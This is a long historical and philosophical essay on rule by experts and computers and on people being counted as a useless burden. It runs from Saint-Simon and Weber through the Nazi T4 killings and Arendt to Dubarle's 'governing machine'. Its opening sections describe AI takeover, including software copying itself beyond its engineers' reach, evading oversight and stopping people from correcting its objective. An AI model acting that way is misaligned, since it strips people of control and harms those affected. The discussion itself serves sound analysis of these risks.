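# Technocratic control by computers and the fear that people will be judged a useless burden: history and philosophy

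## What the worry claims and the terms it uses

Technocratic control by computers means that rulers or officials have a computer work out who should get what and treat the result as final. Writers have feared this since the first electronic computers of the 1940s, and much of the fear comes from older disputes about government by experts. They fear that decisions will stop taking account of values the calculation leaves out, and that people who contribute nothing it records will come to be seen as a burden.

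These are separate claims, though writers often treat them as one. The subordination claim holds that whatever an objective omits stops counting. The superfluity claim holds that people whose standing depends on their function lose that standing when the function disappears, until they become the "useless burden" of a much-quoted passage from the 1990s. Either could come true alone. A hospital that aims for short waiting times may neglect kindness while it still needs every nurse it has. An army that replaces its infantry with machines may stop housing soldiers' families, even though it correctly measured everything it cared about.

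### The terms

Technocracy is rule by people or procedures whose claim to authority rests on technical expertise rather than consent. A central bank is a mild and familiar case. Unelected economists set the interest rate because they are supposed to understand inflation better than voters or ministers do. Many democracies accept this because elected politicians choose the goal, stable prices, and leave only the means to the bank. Parliamentary committees can also question central bankers about their decisions. Software can take over part of the economists' role. In the handbook *Democracy in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a chapter by Bertsou and colleagues compares decisions led by human experts with decisions based on AI. They find that both promise efficiency and evidence, but that AI can make a public decision harder to understand, to question and to hold anyone accountable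 for.

Leaving the means to experts and the ends to everyone else assumes that means and ends can be cleanly separated. Instrumental reason is reasoning about how to achieve a given end efficiently, without considering whether the end is good. A route planner, for example, finds the fastest road to any address but does not assess whether the journey is worth making. The German philosopher Horkheimer (1947), in *Eclipse of Reason*, called this kind of thinking "subjective reason", which "attaches little importance to the question whether the purposes as such are reasonable". He objected that people had come to treat calculating means, which he accepted in itself, as the whole of reason, so that nobody could any longer give a reasoned objection to a bad end.

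Cybernetics is the study of control and communication in machines, animals and societies. The American mathematician Norbert Wiener and his colleagues coined the name in 1947, from the Greek for steersman. Wiener's book *Cybernetics*, published a year later, points out that "governor" comes from the same word by way of Latin. One of the field's early cases was the anti-aircraft gun. To improve its aim, Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow needed to describe the gun, the man pointing it and the pilot trying to get away in a mathematical form that a machine could use. Such a description treats the gunner as a component, and it is easy to imagine one that treats a taxpayer or a ministry the same way.

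Feedback, the central idea of the new field, means using the measured result of an action to correct the next one. A house thermostat set to 20 degrees turns the heating up when the thermometer reads 18 and cuts the fuel when it reads 22. Once somebody has chosen the setting, nobody needs to do anything more. *The Human Use of Human Beings* (Wiener, 1950) explains the need for feedback with the example of a lift. If the outer door opened just because the lift should have arrived, a passenger might step into an empty shaft, so the door must respond to where the lift actually is. Feedback does not guarantee good control, since a badly designed thermostat can make a house swing violently between hot and cold.

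An objective is the quantity that a procedure or program is designed to raise or lower, and anything left out of it has no weight. A thermostat's objective is the gap between the actual temperature and the chosen one, which it keeps small. That gap doesn't include the fuel bill or whether anyone is home, so a thermostat will heat an empty house all winter.

Machine takeover means AI systems gaining control against the will of the people who built or run them. *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (Bales, 2024) describes it as AI systems seizing power in a way that disempowers humans. According to a summary on the legal blog Inside Privacy, *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, the 2026 report discusses a related danger, systems that operate outside anyone's control, and connects it with the ability to evade oversight and carry out long-term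 plans. If the software running an electricity grid copied itself to computers its engineers could not reach, so that they could no longer switch it off, that would be a small takeover. If the same software cut off the poorer districts because a minister had ordered it to, the people living there might be no better off, but it would not be a takeover, because the minister would still be in control.

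### What happens to the things an objective omits

The weak form of the subordination claim is true almost by definition. If a procedure ranks options by a single number that leaves out kindness, then kindness cannot change the ranking. The strong form is that pressure to improve the number will drive down whatever it leaves out. This claim is more interesting and more open to doubt.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) proved a version of the strong form in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. In their model, a person cares about several features of the world, but the machine's objective covers only some of them. Resources are limited, so more of one feature eventually means less of another. The machine keeps raising its score on its objective for as long as it can. If this process settles, every omitted feature ends up at the lowest level it can reach.

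Suppose the process had settled while some omitted feature was still above its minimum. Lowering that feature slightly would free resources, and using them on a feature the objective does cover would raise the objective, so the process could not have settled. The argument requires only that lowering the omitted feature frees resources and that nothing in the objective protects it, so it holds without any hostility to the feature.

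The philosopher Neth shows in *Against Proxy Optimization* that the harm from maximising only part of what matters depends on the starting point. He takes a world with two goods, happiness (x) and beauty (y), whose true value is x + y. Neither can fall below zero, and limited resources require that 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. The best possible world has about 3.32 of each, for a total of 6.64. If someone maximises happiness alone, perhaps because beauty is hard to measure, happiness rises to about 4.25 and beauty falls to zero, for a total of 4.25. That is a loss for a world that began with 3 of each, and so a total of 6, but a slight gain for one that began with 2 of each, and so a total of 4, even though it loses all its beauty.

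According to Neth, maximising a partial measure will eventually leave things worse than they were if some omitted good is now above its minimum and every attainable world with that good at its minimum is worse than the present one. This condition looks easy to meet for most things people would call human values, such as privacy or fair treatment. But the result concerns the long run and gives no rate of decline. It is compatible with real improvement for quite some time, which is one reason governments go on using test scores and GDP. It also assumes relentless pressure to maximise the measure, which few offices have ever sustained.

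### An invented score

In this invented example, an office gives each person a yearly score equal to the tax it expects the person to pay minus the cost of the public services the person uses. No government is known to use this formula. The office scores a worker, an unpaid carer for a disabled relative, and a pensioner. Then machines take over the worker's job, and the office runs the formula again.

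| Person | Expected tax | Services used | Score | Score after machines take the worker's job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worker | 30,000 | 10,000 | +20,000 | −10,000 |
| Unpaid carer | 0 | 12,000 | −12,000 | −12,000 |
| Pensioner | 4,000 | 18,000 | −14,000 | −14,000 |

The carer's row is a case of subordination. She works all day, but the formula has no term for unpaid care, so her work adds nothing to her score. If the office credited her with more than 12,000 for it, she would move into surplus without doing anything differently. The pensioner's deficit depends on the formula covering only one year, which leaves out the forty years he may have spent with a score like the worker's. Somebody chose to count by the year and to leave out unpaid work. Both choices were judgments about what matters, although they look like arithmetic on the office's screen. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*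 (2026), a paper on AI and American administrative law, warns of "values laundering", in which a calculation hides a choice of values behind apparent neutrality. The paper adds that critics have made the same charge against scientific advice to governments, so the practice can occur without a computer.

The worker's score fell by 30,000 for a different reason. The formula still correctly counts everything that had held his score up, but he no longer has a job and pays no tax. This is superfluity, and better measurement does not fix it. Adding a term for unpaid care would correct the carer's score, but a more accurate measure of the worker's economic use would still show that he has none. He needs a reason for public support that does not depend on his usefulness, and the formula has no place for one.

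All three people are now "burdens", although they are the same people as before and nobody in the office meant them any harm. The country is not necessarily poorer either, since the machines may do the worker's job better than he did, with the gain going to their owners. The score does damage only if a further step follows, such as a rule that reduces services for anyone below zero. Such a rule is tempting because every 1,000 that the office withholds from any of the three raises the total by 1,000.

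The example also shows how the two claims can reinforce each other. While the worker had his job, the office had a reason to look after his health, even though the formula leaves health out, because a sick man pays less tax. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model does not include this kind of protection, since omitted goods in it only use up resources. In real economies, many omitted goods survive because they help produce the counted ones. Once machines take his job, the worker's health produces no tax, and spending on it becomes a pure cost. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar argument about whole societies, that economies and states have stayed reasonably close to what people want partly because they could not run without people's work.

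### Three possible judges

The score does not show who is doing the judging. At least three answers are possible, and they lead to quite different fears.

A ruling group may be in control. Ministers, or the owners of the machines, choose the formula knowing what it will do to the carer and the pensioner, and they keep it because it suits them. The computer is then a tool, and the danger is that its owners have little need for anyone else. As long as the worker paid 30,000 a year, they had to keep him healthy and at least somewhat content. *Extreme power concentration*, a study by the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, treats this danger as separate from AI systems seizing power for themselves, but notes that some of the same dynamics could cause either.

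The judge may also be an office procedure, which is the hardest of the three to picture as a villain. The official who wrote the formula retired years ago. Her successors apply it because that is their job, and the finance ministry likes the totals. If the carer complains, each person she reaches can truthfully reply that the decision was not theirs. Nobody in this version wants power over her. Kulveit and colleagues argue that humans could lose their influence over society in much this way, through many separate decisions to rely on machines, without a coordinated grab for power.

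The remaining possibility is a machine with its own aims, which it need not have invented. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) analyse an AI system whose designers gave it an objective that simplifies what they wanted and depends only on outcomes. Under the conditions they set out, a system that behaves simply or even at random is safe, and catastrophe comes from very great competence in pursuing a slightly wrong objective. They also note that most known cases of AI systems exploiting a flawed objective were harmless, and that designers could usually repair the objective afterwards. Neither the worker's tax nor the carer's care would matter to a highly capable machine of this sort unless it served the machine's objective, so all three people might be useless to it, or in its way.

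Any of these judges could use the same software, so its code alone will not show which one a person faces. An attempt to change the formula reveals more. Under a ruling group, the people with the authority to change it refuse. In the office, they could easily change it, but nobody thinks it is their job. With a machine that has taken control, they try to change it and the machine stops them. Real cases can mix all three, and an office procedure may well suit a ruling group that does not want to be held responsible for its decisions.

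The remedy depends on who or what is doing the judging. Elections and courts can restrain a ruling group, at least while it still depends on the people who vote. People judged by a careless office need a right of appeal and a named official who has to answer it. Neither remedy is much use against a machine that its own operators cannot correct, so engineers have to address that danger earlier, when they build and test the system. A warning about "the computer" that leaves the judge unidentified is therefore hard to act on and hard to check against what later happened. A history of this worry needs to establish which judge people feared in each period.

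## Rule by experts and people counted as a cost, before the computer (1819–1951)

Programmes for rule by experts predate the computer by more than a century, and attempts to price a human life by its cost to the public are also older than the computer. The French writer Henri de Saint-Simon combined the two in a few pages of satire in 1819. In the twentieth century, mostly different people took up each idea. American engineers of the 1930s wanted to run a whole economy by calculation and still provide for everyone in it, while German officials used simple arithmetic to justify killing disabled people.

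### Saint-Simon's parable

Saint-Simon was a count who had fought in the American War of Independence and speculated in land during the French Revolution. He asked his readers to suppose that France suddenly lost its fifty best physicists, fifty best poets, fifty best clockmakers and so on through the professions and trades, 3,000 people in all. In a text reprinted in *Textes choisis de Saint-Simon*, he wrote that the nation would become "a body without a soul" and would need at least a generation to recover.

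He then supposed a different accident, in which France kept all its talent but lost 30,000 other people in a single day: the king's brother and the other princes, the ministers, marshals, bishops, prefects and judges, every ministry employee, and the 10,000 richest landowners who lived without working. In his view, the French would be sad, because they are kind, but the state would suffer no harm. Plenty of Frenchmen could be the king's brother just as well, and the landowners' heirs could entertain guests without training.

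Saint-Simon's argument has four steps. France prospers only through progress in the sciences, the fine arts and the trades. Scientists, artists and producers bring about that progress, while princes and prefects do not. The producers therefore deserve first place in the nation. Whatever the nation pays the others is a loss, which Saint-Simon put at 300 to 400 million francs a year, a third or more of the state's budget at the time. The last two steps both assume that only contribution entitles people to authority, so those who contribute nothing have no claim to rule and no obvious claim to be paid.

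Saint-Simon reached this result partly by judging producers on how hard it would be to replace the best of them, and officials on how easy it would be to replace an average one. An ordinary mason outside the top fifty would be as easy to replace as any duke. He could count the mason as useful only by switching to a different test, whether a person's work adds to prosperity. Under that test, he classed all the judges of France as useless.

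Saint-Simon aimed his satire at people with power and money, and he proposed no harm to them. He cared about the poor all his life, and his list of useful people included poets and musicians, so his idea of usefulness was broader than output. The authorities prosecuted him anyway, and the court acquitted him. In February 1820, while the scandal was fresh, a saddler murdered the Duke of Berry, one of the princes on the list.

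Two years after the parable, Saint-Simon described how a class becomes superfluous. Medieval nobles had held political rights because they trained from childhood to fight and could defend the country. After gunpowder arrived, a commoner with a musket could defend it just as well, and the nobles lost their rights because they were no longer needed. This is the full superfluity claim, with a machine as the cause. Saint-Simon presented the change as good news because everyone else gained from it, and he did not ask what would happen if a later invention made commoners superfluous too.

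Saint-Simon wanted the leading industrialists to draw up the national budget, arguing that their success in business had proved they could administer. The banker Laffitte objected that success in business does not prove a talent for serving the public. Saint-Simon answered that even if some industrialists were unfit for the task, only industrialists were fit for it. He was assuming what Laffitte had questioned, and later supporters of rule by experts have often faced the same objection.

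### Who wrote "the administration of things"

Saint-Simon did not write the best-known slogan of this tradition, that the administration of things will replace the government of persons, though writers usually credit him with it. Moatti (2016) notes in *La figure de Saint-Simon dans les discours technocratiques français* that the phrase is only attributed to him. In *Anti-Dühring* (1878), which spread the idea among socialists, Engels found it "already very plainly expressed" in Saint-Simon's work of 1816.

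The historian Ben Kafka, in *The Administration of Things*, traced the saying to Auguste Comte, who was Saint-Simon's secretary and later founded positivism, the doctrine that only science gives real knowledge. Comte wrote in an 1822 essay that "the government of things replaces that of men". Saint-Simon reissued the essay in his own series in 1824 and wanted the credit for it, which helps to explain the confusion about who wrote the line. Engels later changed the wording, and people quote his version.

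The change turned a programme for technocracy into something close to an attack on it. According to Kafka, Comte used "things" in the sense of the philosopher Montesquieu, who defined laws as relations that follow from the nature of things. In Comte's sentence, facts about climate, custom and society, discovered by experts, replace a ruler's whims as the basis for government. In Engels's sentence, the things are what people manage, such as factories and harvests, and workers can manage them without experts.

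The idea behind both versions owes a good deal to Saint-Simon. An essay in a reader from Anarchy Is Order quotes his view that "an enlightened society needs only to be administered", and that one man's power over another always does harm. He hoped administration would free people from being ordered about.

That hope depends on agreement about ends. In a 1958 lecture that *Kafka* quotes, the philosopher Isaiah Berlin argued that where people agree on ends, only questions of means remain, and "experts or machines" can settle those. If officials apply the slogan to people who still disagree about ends, somebody must already have chosen the ends for them.

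### Weber on offices that nobody can leave

The German sociologist Max Weber (1864–1920) studied the administrations that had grown up in the century after Saint-Simon, and he did not expect them to free anyone. In *Economy and Society*, which his widow Marianne published in 1921 and 1922, he described bureaucracy as an ideal type, a deliberately pure model for comparison with real cases. *Weberian Bureaucracy* (Sager and Rosser, 2021) lists the model's main features: a hierarchy of professional officials who follow rules, treat cases impersonally and owe their posts to merit.

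Weber saw such offices as part of rationalisation, the long process in which calculation and general rules replace custom, personal loyalty and magic. He separated two meanings of "rational". The reference entry *formal rationality* (2018) defines formal rationality as the extent to which people can and do use impersonal, quantitative calculation to provide for needs, with money as the best instrument. Substantive rationality is the extent to which the outcome satisfies some ultimate value, such as equality or social justice.

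Suppose a merchant can sell a load of grain for 10 a sack in a rich town or for 4 a sack in a starving village. Choosing the town is formally right because it earns more, but it is wrong by the substantive standard that nobody should starve. Weber pointed out that a market responds to wants that people can pay for. Because the villagers lack money, their hunger is missing from the merchant's accounts even though the accounts are accurate, and better bookkeeping would not add it. Horkheimer and other philosophers later built on this distinction.

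Weber thought offices had the same property by design. In *Bureaucracy*, Weber (1925) wrote that a bureaucracy works "without regard for persons" and comes closer to perfection the more it is "dehumanized", meaning that officials keep love, hatred and everything else that cannot be calculated out of their work. This is very near the subordination claim, but it describes an advantage as well as a danger. An official who works this way ignores a widow's tears, but he also ignores the landlord's bribe. *Bureaucracy* also mentions that people can appeal from a lower office to a higher one by a fixed procedure. The widow had neither protection under a village squire who decided by mood.

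Weber thought such offices would be hard to get rid of for several reasons. They beat every older form of administration in speed, precision and cost, much as a factory beats a workshop, so a state or firm without one falls behind. The population comes to depend on them for food supplies, railways and pensions, and would suffer at once if they stopped. An individual official cannot stop them, because he knows only his own part of the work and lives on his salary. Anyone who seizes power needs the files and the trained staff, so revolutions change the people at the top and leave the office running. In a 1918 essay, Weber compared the office to a living machine and feared that, together with the lifeless machines of the factory, it was building a shell of bondage that people might one day have to live in.

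The Russian Revolution tested this idea. In 1920 two leading Bolsheviks, Bukharin and Preobrazhensky, predicted that bureaucracy would vanish once all healthy adults took turns at administration, and that the administration of things would then begin. In 1939 Stalin told his party that Engels's formula did not apply to a socialist country surrounded by enemies, which needed an army, "punitive organs" and an intelligence service. Weber had expected socialism to need more officials than capitalism, and in the Soviet case he was right. Kafka observes that Stalin's state rested on rejecting Engels's formula, which counts against critics who blamed the Soviet camps on it.

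Weber's account is weaker on whether outsiders can direct a bureaucracy. He looked to a strong parliament and elected leaders to do this. Postwar democracies with very large bureaucracies have changed their pension rules and abolished ministries, which suggests that a bureaucracy can be almost indispensable and still be open to correction.

### Engineers against prices

The word "technocracy" came into use in the United States when William Henry Smyth, an engineer in California, published articles under that title in 1919. In the same year the economist Thorstein Veblen began the essays he collected as *The Engineers and the Price System* (1921). Veblen argued that businessmen regularly practised "sabotage", by which he meant holding back production to keep prices up. A shoe factory might stand idle while people went barefoot, because selling more shoes would lower the profit on each pair.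 In Veblen's view, the engineers, unlike the owners, understood how to run industry at full capacity.

Veblen concluded that a fairly small number of engineers could halt the industrial system by refusing to work, and could then run it themselves through what he called a soviet of technicians. He did not expect this to happen soon, because American engineers seemed to him content to serve the owners. He ended by assuring the owners, with some irony, that they had nothing to fear just yet.

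Howard Scott, who had known Veblen in New York, tried to turn the idea into a movement. In 1932 he worked with Walter Rautenstrauch, an engineering professor at Columbia University, on a survey of American industry measured in energy. The Depression had left close to a quarter of the workforce without jobs while factories stood idle, so Veblen's picture of deliberate waste now seemed to describe everyday life. Scott said that machines were destroying jobs faster than the economy could create them, and that the price system was near collapse. By the end of the year, newspapers across the country were writing about technocracy.

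His remedy was to abolish prices and keep accounts in units of energy. He argued that the dollar changes in value, while the energy needed to heat a litre of water by one degree stays the same. The *Technocracy Study Course* (1934), which the geologist M. King Hubbert largely wrote, sets out the scheme. Engineers would measure all the energy the continent could use in an accounting period, then subtract the energy needed to maintain and extend the factories and to run shared services such as hospitals and schools. They would divide the rest equally among the adults and issue it as certificates.

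Suppose the continent has 1,000 units of energy and 100 adults (the figures are invented). Industry takes 300 units and shared services take 200, which leaves 500, or 5 for each adult. If making a coat uses 0.05 units, a person who wants one hands over certificates for 0.05 units. Each certificate carries its owner's name, so nobody can sell, lend or steal it, and it expires at the end of the period to prevent people from growing rich by saving. The used certificates go back to the engineers, who learn from them how many coats people want.

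The scheme had a serious economic flaw because it priced products only by the energy used to make them. A violin and a bag of nails may take equal energy to make, so they would have the same price in certificates, even though the violin also takes a craftsman's month. People would ask for far more violins than the craftsmen could build, and the engineers would have to ration them by some other rule. Weber had already raised this kind of objection against the economist Otto Neurath, who wanted to plan in physical quantities. Weber argued that without prices, planners have no common measure for deciding which use of scarce materials and skills is better.

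The certificates, however, did not tie anyone's share to what he or she produced. Hubbert reasoned that machines did nearly all the work, so measuring each person's contribution made no sense. The technocrats expected adults to work a short week from about age 25 to 45 and then retire on the same income. The most thorough plan for calculated government before the computer therefore gave no reason to call anyone a useless burden. Its danger was subordination, because engineers would record what every person consumed and voters who wanted something else would have no say.

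The boom lasted only a few months. Reporters discovered that Scott had not had the engineering career he claimed and had run a small floor-wax business. On 13 January 1933 he gave a rambling speech at a New York hotel, which radio stations broadcast nationwide, and later that month Rautenstrauch and other colleagues broke with him. Scott founded Technocracy Inc., whose members wore grey suits and saluted him. It kept a following in the western states and Canada for some years. In 2025 some commentators compared the movement with DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting office.

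Historians have often said that Franklin Roosevelt's New Deal, which began in March 1933, took away the movement's audience by offering jobs at once. William Akin, in *Technocracy and the American Dream* (1977), gave more weight to the technocrats' failure to work out how they would come to power. They despised politics, so they would not run for office, and they had no plan for a strike or a coup either. They expected the country to turn to them when the price system collapsed. Akin's explanation fits the timing rather better, since the public had begun to laugh at Scott two months before Roosevelt took office.

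### Pricing the care of the disabled

In 1920 the retired German law professor Karl Binding and the psychiatrist Alfred Hoche published a short book, *Permitting the Destruction of Life Unworthy of Life*. Germany had just lost a war in which tens of thousands of asylum patients had died of hunger and disease. Binding argued that some lives had permanently lost all value, both for the people living them and for society. He said this was true of dying people who asked for death, people with incurable and severe intellectual disabilities, and unconscious patients who would wake only to misery.

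Binding's safeguards required a board of two doctors and a lawyer to agree unanimously and forbade anyone to override a patient's will to live. But he claimed that people with severe intellectual disabilities had neither a will to live nor a will to die, so the second safeguard did not protect them. His argument starts with people who ask to die and extends to people who have made no such request, based only on the judgment that their lives are worthless.

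Hoche made the economic argument, calling such patients "ballast existences" and reporting that institutional care cost an average of 1,300 marks a year for each of them, or 65,000 marks over the fifty years he thought a patient might live. He described this money as capital withdrawn from the nation for an unproductive purpose. He admitted that a rich and peaceful country could afford it, but wrote that Germany after the war was like an expedition through difficult terrain, with no room for members who could not do their share. His conclusion therefore depended on scarcity, but he did not specify how poor a country would have to be for it to apply.

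The book led to no law in the 1920s, and many doctors rejected it. Ewald Meltzer, who directed an asylum in Saxony and opposed Binding and Hoche, asked his patients' parents whether they would agree to a painless end to their child's life if experts had found the child incurable. Of the 162 who answered, 119 said yes, which shocked him. The result shows how much an expert's verdict could influence even parents, who had strong personal reasons to resist it, though the question was hypothetical and they might not have agreed in practice.

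After 1933 the Nazi state taught children to count people as a cost. Adolf Dorner's mathematics textbook of the mid-1930s put the cost of a mentally ill person at about 4 Reichsmarks a day, while an unskilled worker had less than 2 for each member of his family. Pupils had to calculate the yearly cost of 300,000 patients in care and how many marriage loans of 1,000 Reichsmarks the state could grant with that money. The answers are 438 million Reichsmarks and 438,000 loans. The exercise took for granted that the patients and the young couples were rivals for the same money.

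A poster from about 1938 gave the lifetime cost of a man with a hereditary illness as 60,000 Reichsmarks, with the words "that is your money too" (translation from Fandom's *Action T4*). At the textbook's rate, that sum would pay for about 41 years of care.

### The T4 killings and the Hartheim ledger

In October 1939 Hitler signed an authorisation for doctors to kill incurable patients and backdated it to 1 September, the day the war began. The programme was later called T4 after its Berlin address, Tiergartenstrasse 4. Its staff murdered more than 70,000 patients at six killing centres, 18,269 of them at Hartheim castle near Linz, according to DÖW, the documentation centre of the Austrian resistance.

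This was an office procedure of the kind Weber had described. Asylums filled in a one-page questionnaire on each patient, giving the diagnosis, length of stay and kind of work the patient could do. Three psychiatrists each marked a copy with a red plus for death or a blue minus for life, and a senior psychiatrist made the final decision. The psychiatrists hardly ever saw the patients. Buses then collected the patients selected for death, and staff at the killing centres gassed them, usually within hours of arrival.

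Maike Rotzoll, Gerrit Hohendorf and other historians of medicine compared a sample of about 3,000 of the victims' surviving files with the files of patients who had escaped being killed. Patients whom the asylum described as productive workers were much more likely to survive, and no other criterion mattered as much. This is strong evidence that the superfluity claim described something real, because these patients almost had to be useful to the institution to stay alive.

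In 1945 American soldiers opened a locked filing cabinet at Hartheim and found a bound register. It lists month by month how many patients the six centres "disinfected", meaning gassed. The Holocaust Encyclopedia's *Hartheim Register* gives the total for 1940 as 35,224. By 1 September 1941 the total had reached 70,273, and Kammerhofer (2005) quotes the line recording this in the title of *Die "Hartheimer Statistik"*.

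The statistician who compiled it also calculated the savings. He multiplied 70,273 people by 3.50 Reichsmarks a day to get 245,955.50 a day, or 88,543,980 for a year of 360 days. He assumed that each victim would otherwise have lived another ten years, which brought the total to 885,439,800 Reichsmarks by 1951. He also calculated the quantities of bread, potatoes, meat and jam that the dead would not eat. He left out the work that many patients did in asylum kitchens, laundries and fields, and he counted the whole daily rate as a saving, although an asylum with empty beds still has to heat its buildings and pay its staff.

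The savings in the ledger were added up after the killings, so they cannot have been the reason for each decision. The planners also based their target on population ratios rather than a budget. In October 1939 they reckoned that ten of every 1,000 Germans needed psychiatric care, that five of those ten were in institutions, and that one of those five should die, which gave 65,000 to 70,000 victims for the whole country. The final count was very close to that.

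Cost was one motive among several. Schwanninger points out that racial hygiene, the doctrine that a state should improve its people's heredity, had spread widely among doctors, including many who were not on the far right. The Nazis wanted to strengthen the German people for a "struggle for existence". They had some 400,000 people sterilised under a law of 1933, which did not reduce the cost of caring for anyone already in an asylum. The war added a demand for hospital beds and for buildings to house soldiers and German settlers from the east. From 1940, T4 killed Jewish patients as a group, whether or not they could work, so a calculation of usefulness cannot explain those killings.

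Historians disagree about how much each of these motives mattered. Götz Aly has stressed money, space and resettlement, while Henry Friedlander, in *The Origins of Nazi Genocide* (1995), put racial ideology first and regarded the economic argument mostly as a justification. The evidence allows for both views. Ideology explains why the regime was willing to kill disabled people at all, when other governments in the 1930s also knew what their asylums cost and did not build gas chambers. It also explains why the regime exempted no Jewish patient. For the other patients, the questionnaires show that usefulness decided most cases.

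Clemens von Galen, the Catholic bishop of Münster, attacked the killings in a sermon in August 1941. He argued that if the state may kill people because they are unproductive, it may also kill invalids, injured workers, soldiers who come home crippled, and everyone in the congregation once they grow old. Hitler halted the gassing of asylum patients that month, partly because of public unrest, though the programme had also reached its target. Doctors and nurses went on killing with drugs and starvation until 1945, and historians now estimate the total dead across Europe at about 300,000.

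The killing spread as the bishop had feared, but the new victims had even less protection than his congregation. They included forced labourers from eastern Europe, whom the regime had brought to Germany only for their work, and concentration camp prisoners. According to DÖW, between 8,000 and 10,000 prisoners died at Hartheim in 1941, 1942 and 1944, and so did several hundred labourers who were no longer fit to work.

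### Arendt on superfluous people

The philosopher Hannah Arendt, a German Jew who had fled to the United States, gave the idea of superfluous people its best-known form in *The Origins of Totalitarianism* (1951). Her account begins well before the camps, with nineteenth-century capitalism. She argued that it produced men for whom it had no work, and that many of them went to the colonies, where they learned to treat other people as disposable. After the First World War, new borders and revolutions left millions of refugees without a state. In her account, nobody wanted these refugees even enough to oppress them, and they had lost membership of a community that would guarantee rights at all, which was more basic than any particular right.

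Arendt saw the concentration camps as the place where the regimes tried out total domination, which proceeds in three stages. The first destroys the legal person. The police arrest people who have done nothing, so that no act of theirs can explain or change what happens to them. The second destroys the moral person by making a good choice impossible. Arendt's example is a Greek mother whom the Nazis told to choose which of her three children they should kill. The last destroys individuality through hunger, torture and routine, until prisoners only react and no longer act on their own initiative. A person in that condition is interchangeable with any other, which is what Arendt meant by making human beings superfluous as human beings.

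Arendt used "superfluous" to mean more than having no job. A prisoner who works until he collapses has a use, but the camp can replace him at any moment and it doesn't matter who he is. Arendt extended this to the guards and even the leaders, who she thought saw themselves as mere instruments of history or nature and so as equally replaceable. Her concern was whether it makes any difference that a particular person exists, whereas the worry about economic uselessness is about what people can do.

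She insisted that the camps made no economic sense, and she did not think that calculation had built them. The Nazis used scarce trains to carry Jews to their deaths while the army was short of transport, and they killed skilled workers whom the war industry needed. Anyone who looked for a sensible purpose behind this would miss what was new about it, the attempt to prove that power can do anything to people. T4 fits her account less well, since its officials did count the bread and the bed space, though the regime had decided to kill before anyone worked out the savings.

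She also saw a danger in calculating people's usefulness, since others may be tempted to get rid of those who seem useless. Growing populations, unemployment and statelessness, she wrote, keep making masses of people superfluous "if we continue to think of our world in utilitarian terms". She warned that the methods of the camps might therefore outlast Hitler and Stalin, as a temptation wherever political or economic misery seemed to have no decent remedy. By making this depend on utilitarian thinking, she placed the cause in a way of judging people that a society could give up, rather than in the number of people or the machines that do their work. She did not want to abolish administration, however. In a late interview that Kafka cites, she called the administration of things both "an awful idea" and a necessity.

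## Cybernetics and the governing machine (1948–1950)

Every scheme for government by experts before 1945 relied on clerks to do the arithmetic. The electronic computers that came out of the Second World War could calculate the path of a shell in thirty seconds, which took a skilled person at least two days. On 28 December 1948, Dominique Dubarle asked in the Paris newspaper *Le Monde* what would happen if a state used such machines for its political decisions. He called the result a *machine à gouverner*, or governing machine.

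Dubarle was a Dominican friar trained in mathematical logic. According to Futuribles' *DUBARLE Dominique*, he later became dean of philosophy at the Catholic Institute of Paris. He was reviewing Wiener's *Cybernetics*, which had come out two months earlier. Johnson (2014) writes in *'French' Cybernetics* that Wiener wrote the book because a Paris publisher suggested it over lunch, and that neither man expected it to sell. It became a bestseller, but no French translation appeared until 2014, so people who couldn't read English had to rely on articles like Dubarle's.

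### Government as a game

Dubarle spent most of the article on machines that already existed or seemed close, including a device to read print aloud to blind people, an anti-aircraft predictor, a machine to run a postal cheque centre and one to play chess. Each collects data, works methodically on a set problem and reaches a solution, which can be a decision or a piece of knowledge. He then argued that a machine of this kind could in principle govern. *Règne machinal* (2021), a pamphlet by the French anti-technology group Pièces et main d'œuvre, reprints his text, which is clearer in several places than the English version in Wiener's later book.

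Dubarle's argument starts from the statistical regularity of people in large numbers. A clothing firm, for example, can estimate how many households will buy a coat next winter without knowing which ones. He imagined a machine that would collect figures on production and markets, then work out the most likely developments from people's average psychology and the measures a government could take at that moment. The English version refers to measurable quantities instead of government measures. This loses an important part of the idea, because a machine that can compare the effects of different policies gives advice as well as forecasts.

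Human affairs can only be given probable values, so the governing machine would have to work with probabilities, unlike the exact calculators of 1948. Dubarle thought this made the task harder but not impossible, since the anti-aircraft predictor could already estimate where a dodging pilot would most probably be. The chess machine showed that a computer could also choose a good move, within limits.

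Dubarle connected prediction with choice by using game theory, which the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern had set out in a 1944 book. A game in their sense is any situation where each player's result depends on the others' choices as well as their own, such as a wage dispute or a grain market. The rules fix what each player may do and what they gain or lose from each outcome. Dubarle treated government as a game with a fairly large number of players, a great deal of data and incomplete rules.

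A state with the machine would be the shrewdest player in every field, and the only one able to coordinate decisions across all of them. Unlike a grain merchant, it would know about railways, wages and credit as well as grain. Dubarle concluded that the state could leave any other player with a choice between almost immediate ruin and cooperation with the plan, simply by playing the game, "without outside violence". Lovers of the *meilleur des mondes*, he added, had plenty to dream about. The phrase is the French title of Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*, an allusion lost in the English version, which translates it as "the best of worlds".

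### How foresight can replace force

An invented example shows how this coercion could work. As part of its plan, the state asks a merchant to sell his grain now at a fixed price, which would earn him 3. If he secretly holds it until spring, when grain is scarce, he earns 6, unless the state foresees this. In that case, the state builds up a reserve and sells it in spring, so the price collapses and he loses 10 without any police involvement.

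If the state foresees a share p of such moves, holding the grain back earns the merchant 6(1 − p) − 10p = 6 − 16p on average. Following the plan earns 3, so it is better when p is above 3/16, or about 19%.

| Share of moves the state foresees | Average result of holding back | Result of following the plan |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6 | 3 |
| 10% | 4.4 | 3 |
| 18.75% | 3 | 3 |
| 25% | 2 | 3 |
| 50% | −2 | 3 |

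A state that misses four moves out of five can therefore still make obedience the better bet, and a cautious merchant would obey even if it missed somewhat more. A larger loss also lowers the threshold. If the merchant would lose 20 instead of 10, the state needs to foresee only about 12% of such moves. Governments without computers have long relied on this by setting heavy penalties for smuggling, though they seldom caught the smugglers.

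Better foresight also allows the state to offer worse terms. Once the state foresees half of all moves, the merchant loses 2 on average by holding back, so he would do better to follow even a plan that loses him 1. He would refuse such a plan only if he could leave the grain trade altogether. Dubarle calls this "cooperation", but the merchant may follow the plan without agreeing to it.

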